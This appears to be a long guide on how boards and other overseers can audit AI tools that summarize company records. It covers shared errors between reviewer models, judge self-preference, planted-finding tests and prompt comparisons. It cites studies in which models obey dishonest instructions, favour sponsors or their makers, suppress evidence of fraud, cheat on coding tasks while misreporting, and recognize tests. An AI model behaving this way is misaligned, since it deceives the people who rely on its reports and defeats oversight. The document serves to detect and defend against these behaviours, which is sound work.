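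The method has been tested on model decisions, not on collections of documents, but an overseer could adapt it to check whether the tool's data is missing records. The company would commit to an index of everything in the data, and she would then secretly look up 100 incidents from the ambulance service's list. Staff couldn't add just those 100 files, because they wouldn't know which ones she had chosen. If she can copy all the data before drawing the sample, she gets the same protection without cryptography.

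## Choosing the model and where it runs

A board can have complete, unaltered records and still miss a problem because the model that reads them doesn't recognize it. Suppose a chemical plant uses an AI system to sort incident reports, and the system classifies a relief valve's two failed pressure tests as routine maintenance. If the board's analysis tool runs on the same model, it will probably classify them the same way, because the same training shaped how both systems rate severity. A shared miss like this, where the reviewer overlooks a fault for the same reason as the system under review, can happen even if nobody has tampered with either system.

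Two copies of a model can disagree, because their output is partly random and their instructions may differ. A second copy is less useful the more often both copies miss the same faults.

### The chance that both miss a fault

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability *p*. Their misses have a correlation *ρ* (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 if one reviewer's misses say nothing about the other's and 1 if both always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

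*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss it, and the second is the extra risk from their similarity. If each reviewer misses one fault in five, so that *p* is 0.2, the results are:

| Correlation | Both miss the fault | Second reviewer catches a fault the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column, which equals (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *p*), matters most when an overseer checks an AI system's work, because the system has already missed the fault.

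These figures assume that she follows up every fault that either reviewer flags. If she follows up only the faults that both flag, she will miss 28% of all faults at a correlation of 0.5, which is more than she would miss with one reviewer.

A more independent reviewer can also be a worse choice if it is less accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for reviewers with different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

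*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose another developer's model misses 40% of faults, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.3 with the first model's. Then 13.9% of faults will get past both models, compared with 12% for two copies of the first model whose misses have a correlation of 0.5.

### Why extra copies add little

If *n* reviewers are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, their average verdict is about as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent reviewers. The formula comes from survey research, where researchers learn less about a city by interviewing five members of one household than by interviewing five strangers. At a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers count as 1.7 independent ones, a hundred count as 1.98, and no number of them can count as more than 2.

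Backup equipment has a similar problem. A plant may install two pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a flood will stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the beta factor is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Ghanem applies the beta-factor model to AI reviewers.

In the engineering model, if copies have a miss rate of 0.2 and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, every copy misses the same 111 of 1,000 faults. Each copy also misses a random tenth of the other 889, for a total of 200. Two copies both miss the 111 and about 9 others, or 120 in all, whereas two independent reviewers with the same miss rate would both miss only 40. A third copy reduces the number that all copies miss to 112, and adding more copies cannot reduce it below 111.

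The figure of 111 is a worst case. The same miss rate and correlation could also arise if faults ranged gradually from easy to hard, with none that every copy was certain to miss. Under one such statistical model, five copies would all miss about 59 faults, and adding more copies would slowly keep reducing that number. Comparing reviewers two at a time can't show which explanation is right.

A much larger comparison suggests that nearly all models do fail on some of the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed the same 17. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted about 7 such problems. Seventeen problems are a small sample, and mathematics is different from reading company records, but the result is a reason not to rely on pairwise correlations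 alone to predict shared failures.

### How similar different models are

Using a model from another family (a different developer's line of related models) usually reduces the overlap, but often by less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A different brand name is weak evidence of a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong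 answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent reviewers. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent reviewers with the same accuracy.

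Many of the sentences were ambiguous, which could have made the models look more alike. But even on sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

Three of the studies compared correlations within and between model families. Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true, so their figures may not apply to the models' written answers.

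| Study and task | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Choosing a second model from a different family helps only modestly. At a miss rate of 20%, Kohli's figures imply that a second model from the same family would catch 45% of the faults the first one missed, while a model from another family would catch 49%. Kohli had only two same-family pairs, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families.

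Gorbett and colleagues found that, with their first type of probe, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With the second type, the rates were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would learn more by testing the two models she plans to use than by comparing their developers.

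*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because all forecasters get surprising events wrong.

None of these figures compares a model with an exact copy of itself. Ghanem estimated that a conventional internal audit would find 5.9% of certain faults, assuming that 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses had a common cause. That implies a correlation of about 0.89. Copies with identical prompts and filters might be that similar, but the related models in the table are not. At a correlation of 0.5 and Ghanem's miss rate of 0.1, a second reviewer would catch 45% of what the first missed, instead of about 10%. That would weaken the argument for replacing the model before replacing the auditor.

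### Experiments with a second reviewer

Studies of actual reviews are closer to an overseer's situation. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a model that reviewed its own work twice found 42.7% of the errors. When a different model did one of the two reviews, the pair found 56.7%. Two reviews by other strong models found about as many.

The benefit of using a different model depended on the material. The study scored reviewers on how many errors they found and how many of their warnings were correct. On documents, a different model scored 42.1% and the same model 24.5%. On code, the same model did slightly better, 40.7% to 37.2%, perhaps because it could use its own programming knowledge. Small, cheap models from other developers scored 24% to 27% overall, below the 28.6% for a same-model review. An overseer who reads mostly documents therefore has good reason to use another developer's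 model, if that model is strong.

The benefit of a review also depends on the model under review. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex benefited from reviewing its own draft, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did not. The most likely explanation is that Claude had already checked its first draft more thoroughly, so there was less left to find in a second review.

Some pairs of models resist particular kinds of pressure better than others. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave models misleading cues, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer. Adding a second model from the same family recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and which model from another family worked best depended on the type of cue. An overseer who mainly worries that records contain lines like "the safety team has approved this" should choose a second model that resists appeals to authority.

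### Whether models favor their own family

A reviewer might notice a fault and still judge it too leniently because a related model wrote the text. This differs from self-attribution bias, which depends on the conversation presenting an action as the reviewer's own.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judge models favor answers from their own model family, using four older open-weight families. Each judge compared pairs of answers in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total, and no model judged its own answers. In a simple comparison, the Qwen judge appeared to favor Qwen answers by 16 percentage points, but much of that gap arose because Qwen's answers were better. The estimate fell to 7.6 points when the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. All four judges favored their own family, by between 3.4 points for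 Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

Familiar writing may explain part of this preference. Text from the judges' own family was about twice as predictable to them, word by word, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the judges' choice in 55.4% of pairs, so an overseer who asks a model to compare two accounts should ask in both orders.

Models can favor their own output even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. When code failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as an unrelated model's, though 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four of the models showed no clear preference.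 In a separate test of following instructions, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

Removing names from the records may not help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and they favored answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the preference for their own answers by only about 8%. But in the word-matching experiment by Lehr and colleagues, the model's name accounted for nearly all of the bias. The first test probably measures a preference for familiar text, and the second an association with a name.

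Other researchers found little or no preference:

- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after allowing for quality. The apparent preference came from two judges that gave inflated ratings and from real differences in quality.
- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to score explanations of how AI models work internally. Neither consistently favored its own family.
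- *Play Favorites* (2025) found family preference in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama, although Awuni and colleagues later found a small one in Llama.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. A model that gets a hard question wrong will tend to approve the same wrong answer from anyone, which can look like favoritism when the answer is its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats equally wrong answers from a similar model. Results also vary by model and task, so an overseer can't apply the 3.4 to 8.4 point figure to her own tool. There is reason for caution even when the judge and the model it evaluates come from different families. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that all nine of their judges gave higher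 scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, after allowing for accuracy.

### Comparing the options

An overseer has to weigh the risk of shared misses against capability, secrecy, cost and control.

| Option | Capability | Confidentiality | Cost | Who could change it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplied by the overseen party | Can be the best available, but most likely to share misses if the company also used it to do the work | Records can stay with the company, but it may see the overseer's questions | Low, sometimes free | The overseen party and the model's developer |
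| Another developer's model | Can be equally strong | Records go to an outside firm, possibly a rival | Usage fees and setup | That developer and whoever manages the account |
| Open-weight model run by the overseer | Often weaker than the best closed models | Records can stay on her own computers | Equipment and technical staff | Her technicians or hosting company |
| Two models side by side | Finds more faults but raises more false alarms | Only as good as the less private of the two | Roughly double, plus time to settle differences | The same people, though a change to one model may show up as a disagreement |
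| Human checks of decisive points | Good judgment on a few records, but too slow for all of them | Checkers see secrets and need confidentiality terms | Highest per record | Whoever chooses the records or pays the checkers |

The model a company supplies is sometimes the only one that can do the job in time. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to study OpenAI's agents. If the company doesn't develop AI, the supplied model is less of a concern when nobody there used it to write, sort or act on the records.

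An open-weight model gives the overseer the most control over updates. She can keep one version indefinitely and check the digest of its file before each use. The digest doesn't cover the system prompt or the search software, so she has to save those too. If she is investigating OpenAI, running its open-weight model GPT-oss-120B on her own computers would stop the company from altering it, but the model still wouldn't be independent, because it belongs to the same family as OpenAI's other models. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B was about six times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from an unrelated model.

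An overseer who uses two models should read the source record wherever the models disagree, because a vote would hide the disagreement. This can be a lot of work. If each model wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 harmless records, she may have to read up to 1,000 false alarms, instead of 500 with one model.

She can also detect some shared errors where the models agree. Gorbett and colleagues gave models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and she can tell this without an answer key. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't detect shared errors when the models consistently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one.

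### Running the tool without exposing secrets

A company may refuse to send trade secrets or customer files to an outside model, and the overseer may refuse to use a computer that the company can alter. The attested hardware that makes records hard to forge can also address both concerns:

1. The two sides agree on the model, the software and what the final report may contain.
2. The overseer's tool starts in the protected part of the computer. Both sides check the hardware's signed statement to confirm that it is the agreed version.
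3. The company encrypts the records so that only the protected program can read them.
4. The program releases the agreed report but not the records.

The company can't secretly change the tool, and the overseer can't take copies of the files. A report can still reveal a secret, so their agreement should cover redaction. If the tool uses a closed model, the model's developer also has to allow its weights to run there. An open-weight model doesn't require negotiating that permission.

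As Ghanem warns, none of this shows that the model judged the records correctly, and researchers have found ways to extract information from such hardware. Mathematical proofs could instead show that a model did its calculations correctly, but they aren't yet practical for the largest models.

A simpler arrangement uses a computer with no network connection, kept on the company's premises. The overseer brings the model on a drive, checks its digest before and after the work, and leaves the drive behind. This costs less, but the company controls the building, so she needs to seal the machine or have someone watch it.

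### Human checks of decisive points

Human reviewers don't share a model, prompt or filter with an AI system, but both may struggle with the same difficult records. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent reviewers, while a panel of nine models was equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 on the same tasks. The estimate treats people as interchangeable, but a company's own engineers may not be if they all report to one manager.

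Checking everything by hand is rarely possible. At two minutes each, 300,000 documents would take 10,000 hours. Spending twenty minutes on each of the 50 most important points would take about 17 hours. A point is important if correcting it could change the overseer's decision. For the chemical plant, the important points would include whether the valve failed both tests, who allowed the plant to keep running and whether anyone has since repaired the valve. The checker should settle these points from the test certificates and emails without first reading the AI summary.

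An ordinary computer program can check some decisive points more cheaply, such as by listing every valve that failed its latest test. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same answer, and it hasn't been trained on what counts as routine. Ghanem's highest grade for separate components therefore allows such checks. But if the export is incomplete, the program will have the same gaps as the AI tool, and it finds only what its author thought to look for.

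The overseer should also save some of the checkers' time for a random sample of records that the model did not flag.

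## Testing the tool before relying on it

An overseer who picks a strong model from an independent developer can still get a summary that leaves out a failed safety test, because whoever writes the model's instructions may have told it to omit the test. Experiments suggest that a language model is more likely than a human aide to follow such an instruction, so the overseer should test the tool on records whose contents she already knows.

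### Obeying a dishonest instruction

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI systems respond when asked to cheat. In one task, an agent reports ten die rolls on behalf of another person, who earns one cent for each point reported and so gains from exaggeration. In the study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI agent. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions.

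In a second task, people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so an agent who declared too little took money from the charity.

GPT-4 and the human agents both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time with the die rolls and 61% with the taxes, compared with 42% and 26% for the human agents, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study. In a follow-up with die rolls, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time.

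The researchers also tested three warnings, or guardrails: a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting "under any circumstances." They put each warning either in the system prompt or at the end of the person's own instructions. The ban at the end of the instructions worked best in both tasks, though even specific bans usually didn't eliminate the cheating. A company's general promise that its tool "acts with integrity" is therefore weak protection. An overseer would probably do better to add a specific ban to her own question, such as "Do not leave out a failed pressure test because a manager rated it minor."

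People also cheated more when they could be vague. In an earlier experiment with 597 participants, about 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, 75% when they had to write exact rules for a machine, and only about 15% when they could set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit." A manager who would never write "hide the valve failures" might tell a tool to "emphasize progress," so a vague goal in a system prompt deserves as much attention as an explicit exclusion.

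The models in these experiments are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on current ones. Related work suggests that the results would depend heavily on the model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) counted how often AI agents cheated while working in teams. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. Cheating in a team is different from slanting a summary on request, but the models differed so much that an overseer can't assume her tool behaves like another one.

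### What ordinary summaries change

Summaries also change the tone of a text when nobody asks for it. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then labeled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

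Few summaries turned praise into criticism or the reverse. In the interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, in 9% to 13% of summaries, depending on the model. Between 7% and 9% went from neutral to negative. An overseer should worry more about changes from negative to neutral, because they make a problem look routine. Some of the measured changes may be labeling errors. The models also date from the time of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

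In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles written by 27 systems. They counted a summary as framed if its wording or omissions favored one interpretation of events. For example, a human-written summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a system's version described "a growing scandal." Several large models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, framed stories more often than the human writers did. They did so even in health and science, where the human writers framed 31% of summaries.

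An overseer who finds a slant can't assume that someone ordered it. She needs to know how much the same model changes the text without the company's instructions.

### Favoring the company over the reader

A mild instruction can be enough to make a model act against its user's interests. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants, with a system prompt that suggested, but didn't require, prioritizing airlines that paid the company a commission. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

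In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight, and many models brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But the models that mentioned a sponsored flight failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Fact-checking those answers would not have revealed the conflict of interest.

Loyalty to a company can also lead to more serious omissions. In a scenario from *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026), most of the tested AI agents suppressed evidence of fraud and harm to serve a company's profits.

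Readers can resist some of this by asking for a particular format. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment and added requests that a customer could make. A short request for a table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Directors could similarly ask for a table of every failed safety test, with its date, result and current status, though the table would still omit any records the tool never received.

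### Planting known findings

A planted finding is a known problem that an overseer puts among the records to see whether the tool reports it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a related method, adding misleading records to a company's data to see how AI agents respond. Its software blocks and logs every change the agents attempt. An overseer needs a similar barrier, since an invented valve failure could shut down a real plant. For the chemical company, she could proceed as follows:

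1. Copy the records and plant the findings only in the copy.
2. Have someone outside the company write them, using real incidents from earlier years with the names, dates and equipment changed.
3. Spread them across emails, reports and spreadsheets, and across the beginning, middle and end of long documents. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries resembled the start of a text more than the rest.
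4. Decide in advance what counts as reporting a finding. "The relief valve failed two pressure tests" would count, but "maintenance items remain under review" would not.
5. Ask the questions that directors normally ask, and count how many planted findings appear in the answers.
6. Ask about each missing one by name. If the tool can then find it, the record was available and the tool left it out. Otherwise, check whether the tool can reach the file at all.

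If a tool suppresses a share *s* of findings at random, the chance that it reports all *n* planted ones is (1 − *s*)^*n*. A tool that suppresses 20% of findings would report all 15 planted ones only 3.5% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence against suppression on that scale, but much weaker evidence against rarer suppression.

| Share of findings suppressed | Chance of reporting all 15 | Number needed for a 95% chance of at least one miss | Number needed for a 99% chance |
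|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 3.5% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 21% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 46% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 74% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 86% | 299 | 459 |

Each time the suppressed share halves, the overseer needs about twice as many planted findings.

A tool's settings seldom hide documents at random. A filter that skips drafts hides every draft, so the overseer could expose it by planting one draft but not by planting a thousand emails. The variety of planted findings therefore matters as much as their number. The overseer should plant several on each subject that managers might want to hide, including some that name the most senior people.

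A missed finding doesn't prove slant either, because a tool that loses 10% of everything through ordinary error would miss at least one of 15 planted findings 79% of the time. To tell error from slant, she can also plant favorable facts of similar importance, such as a valve that passed a difficult test. If the tool reports 45 of 50 favorable facts but only 35 of 50 damaging ones, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 15 facts of each kind and similar rates, the margin would be about 28 points, and she couldn't tell whether the gap was due to chance.

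### Running the same records under two sets of instructions

Planted findings can show that a tool fails to report bad news, but not whether its instructions are the cause. To find out, the overseer can run the same records through the same model with the supplied system prompt and with a neutral one. Any consistent difference must come from the prompt.

So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, used this design to measure the effect of changing the two sentences in a prompt that told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version of the prompt asked for objective advice. They asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on projects such as a $75,000 research program. The models also saw a memo showing that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million.

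When projected income was just below the target, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget than when the bonus was safe. The increase was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. The recommended cuts didn't change when the spending couldn't affect the bonus.

The evidence that loyalty to the chief executive caused the extra cuts is suggestive but not strong. The difference from the auditor's version could be due to chance (*p* = 0.065), though the difference from the board's and auditor's versions combined was clearer (*p* = 0.027). Eight models were tested, none of them current. Five recommended significantly larger cuts when they reported to the chief executive and the bonus was at stake, but the models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

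So and Imas also tried to remove the effect. They told the four models still available that the bonus was a conflict of interest they should disregard. This reduced the extra cuts by 81%, from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general instruction to identify conflicts reduced the extra cuts by about a quarter, which could have been chance. As in the die-roll experiments, a specific instruction worked better than a general one.

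An overseer could run her own comparison on 60 incident files, each containing one damaging fact. Suppose the tool reports the fact under both prompts in 40 files, under neither in 6, only under the neutral prompt in 12, and only under the supplied prompt in 2. The comparison depends on the 14 files where the results differ. If the prompts were equally good, each of those files would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

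Since a model's output is partly random, she should also run the supplied prompt twice to see how often the results differ. She needs to check the neutral prompt too, because asking a model to be fair doesn't guarantee that it will be. In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to serve only the customer. Deleting suspicious lines from the supplied prompt one at a time gives a clearer comparison than adding a request to be neutral.

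### Exchanging the names

A model may favor one company over another regardless of the prompt. The overseer can check for this by giving the model the same facts with the company names swapped.

*Value Leakage* tested career advice this way. A user with an interesting job had an offer of better pay for duller work, and asked the model for research to help them decide. One relevant paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, its maker, but in only 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic and might leave. It also described the paper as more favorable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 6% when the user already worked there. Even users who saw that warning couldn't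 tell from a single answer how the company's name had affected it. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google.

Detecting a small bias requires a large test. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories on those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient toward their own makers, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google were not. On a scale where 1 would mean complete favoritism, the effect was 0.15 for xAI and 0.04 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper warn that normal use would not reveal such a bias, so a director who tries the exchange on five documents and notices nothing has little evidence that the tool is unbiased.

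For the chemical company, the overseer could swap its name with a competitor's, or a senior manager's name with a contractor's. She also has to change any product names, towns and job titles that would reveal who is who. She should run the original and altered versions in separate sessions, and whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which version is which.

If the names make a difference, removing them is safer than asking the model to ignore them. In another *Value Leakage* experiment, programming agents graded answers labeled with the names of different AI models. Asking for a fair assessment removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the names, removed it from both. Removing names doesn't help with a bias toward familiar writing.

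### Asking for the configuration

Some biases are easier to find by reading the settings than by testing. The line about Elon Musk and Donald Trump in Grok's instructions affected only searches that turned up particular accusations, so a thousand questions on other subjects would not have revealed it. The overseer should ask the company in writing for the full configuration, including the vendor's part, with a deadline and a named person responsible for the answer.

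She can then test whether the answer is complete. Her technicians set up a second copy of the tool from the disclosed settings and run both several times on the same records. If the original keeps omitting facts that the copy reports, the company or the vendor has probably left something out.

Asking the tool whether it is biased is quick, but the answer is useful evidence only if the tool admits to bias. In one *Value Leakage* test, the user asked for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned that an answer of 40 million or less would send money to a good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in its reasoning.

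Asking a model what it would do is an unreliable way to test it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found only a weak relationship between models' stated willingness to take shortcuts and their cheating on impossible coding tasks, though it tested too few models to measure the relationship precisely. The models clearly explained the problem with the task to the user in only 27% of 264 cases of cheating.

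### When a clean result is misleading

Planted findings may be too obvious. An invented email that reads "URGENT: we are hiding a safety failure" will stand out from real ones, in which engineers use abbreviations and assume the reader knows the background. Before the test, the overseer can mix ten planted records with ten real ones and ask an engineer from another company to pick out the fakes. If the engineer can do it easily, the planted records need rewriting. Real incidents don't need disguising, so the overseer can also use ones she already knows about from an outside source, such as the ambulance service.

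A second danger is that the tool recognizes the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a tool is untrustworthy, and an untrustworthy tool would misbehave in 1% of tests. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that it is untrustworthy falls below 1 in 20,000. But if an untrustworthy tool could recognize every test and behave well, the same results would leave the chance at 50%.

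Current models sometimes react to being tested. Adding a note that the question was part of an evaluation reduced the average bias in the *Value Leakage* estimation task. In the study by Finke and Casper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 speculated that the user might be checking whether it would accept fabricated documents about Anthropic. The test should therefore look like ordinary work. The overseer should use a director's normal account, ask normal questions and mix planted records with real ones over several weeks. Neither the prompt nor the file names should mention a test, and the company's staff shouldn't know the dates.

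The tool's configuration may also change after it passes the test. Kovařík and colleagues cite HP printers that accepted other makers' ink during testing but rejected it after a later software update. HP had programmed the change to take effect months after the update, which made it harder to detect. An overseer can reduce this risk by keeping every component, including the system prompt and search software, at the version she tested and requiring a new test before any change takes effect.

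Repeating the tests unannounced can catch changes that nobody reports. Suppose someone configures the tool to give slanted summaries in 3 months of the year, around important board votes. If the overseer tests in 4 months chosen at random, she has about a 75% chance of testing in at least one of those 3. If she tests in 6 months, the chance is 91%. She should also test just before each important vote, when a slanted summary would do the most harm.

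## Using AI summaries of board papers

An AI summary of board papers can mislead directors if the papers leave something out, even if the tool passed every earlier test. Managers write most of these papers, executives edit them, and the corporate secretary, the officer who organizes board meetings, assembles them into a board pack. The secretary's office uploads the pack to a board portal, a secure website where directors read papers and vote. Many portals now include an AI that summarizes the pack.

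The secretary's office usually administers the portal and so decides which documents the AI can read. The portal's vendor typically picks the model and writes most of its instructions. Even if nobody intends a slant, directors get a selection from papers that management has already chosen.

Many directors use general chatbots instead. In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey*, 58% used ChatGPT for board work and 53% used Microsoft Copilot, while 5% chose "other board-management AI." Management doesn't write the instructions for a director's personal ChatGPT account, but it still assembles the board pack that the chatbot summarizes.

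### What the surveys show

Companies that sell board software produced many of the available figures. OnBoard, a portal vendor, had surveyed 531 governance professionals by June 1, 2026. The magazine Corporate Board Member and the Diligent Institute, the research arm of another portal vendor, surveyed 104 directors of US public companies for *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*. The accounting firm Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of corporate secretaries and company lawyers, surveyed 92 public and 14 private companies in March and April 2026 for Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026).

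| Survey | Use of AI | Policy on directors' use |
|---|---|---|
| OnBoard | 92% of directors used it for board work | 63% of boards had no formal policy; 6% had one they enforced |
| Corporate Board Member and Diligent | 82% of directors used it in the past six months, and about 30% used it to summarize board papers | 54% reported no guidance; 6% reported a formal policy for the board |
| Deloitte, public companies | 71% of respondents didn't know whether directors had used it for meetings | 51% had no policy or guidance for the board |

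Diligent reports that 69% of the same 104 directors had no formal policy. This is consistent with the 54% figure because some companies give informal guidance without a policy. Diligent also advertises an "AI Board Member" and promises that directors will know "nothing was missed." It can't justify that promise if the tool reads only what the company uploads.

Other surveys give lower figures. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (2026), by the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) and the board-software company Orgbrain, found that 75% of respondents used AI in board work in some form. DeNicola and colleagues report that in PwC's 2025 survey, 35% of directors said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight. PwC asked about boards rather than individual directors, and asked months earlier, so its figure doesn't show that the vendors exaggerated. But a vendor's survey may attract people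 who already like technology.

The most worrying figure is Deloitte's 71%, because most respondents help run board meetings. If they don't know which directors rely on AI summaries, they can't tell the board when several directors have read the same faulty one. The existing policies also do more to protect secrets than to ensure accuracy. Among the public companies, 28% had guidance on security or confidentiality, but only 8% expected anyone to check the AI's output.

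Executives seem unlikely to object to boards using AI. In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey conducted with the research group The Conference Board, 99% of executives thought the board should use AI for oversight. A board that wants its own AI tool can reasonably ask for one.

### Whether AI narrows the information gap

In *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (2025), a Hoover Institution paper, Larcker, Seru and colleagues expect AI to narrow the gap between boards and management. They also expect directors to spend more time preparing because they will have more to read, although vendors promise that preparation will take less time.

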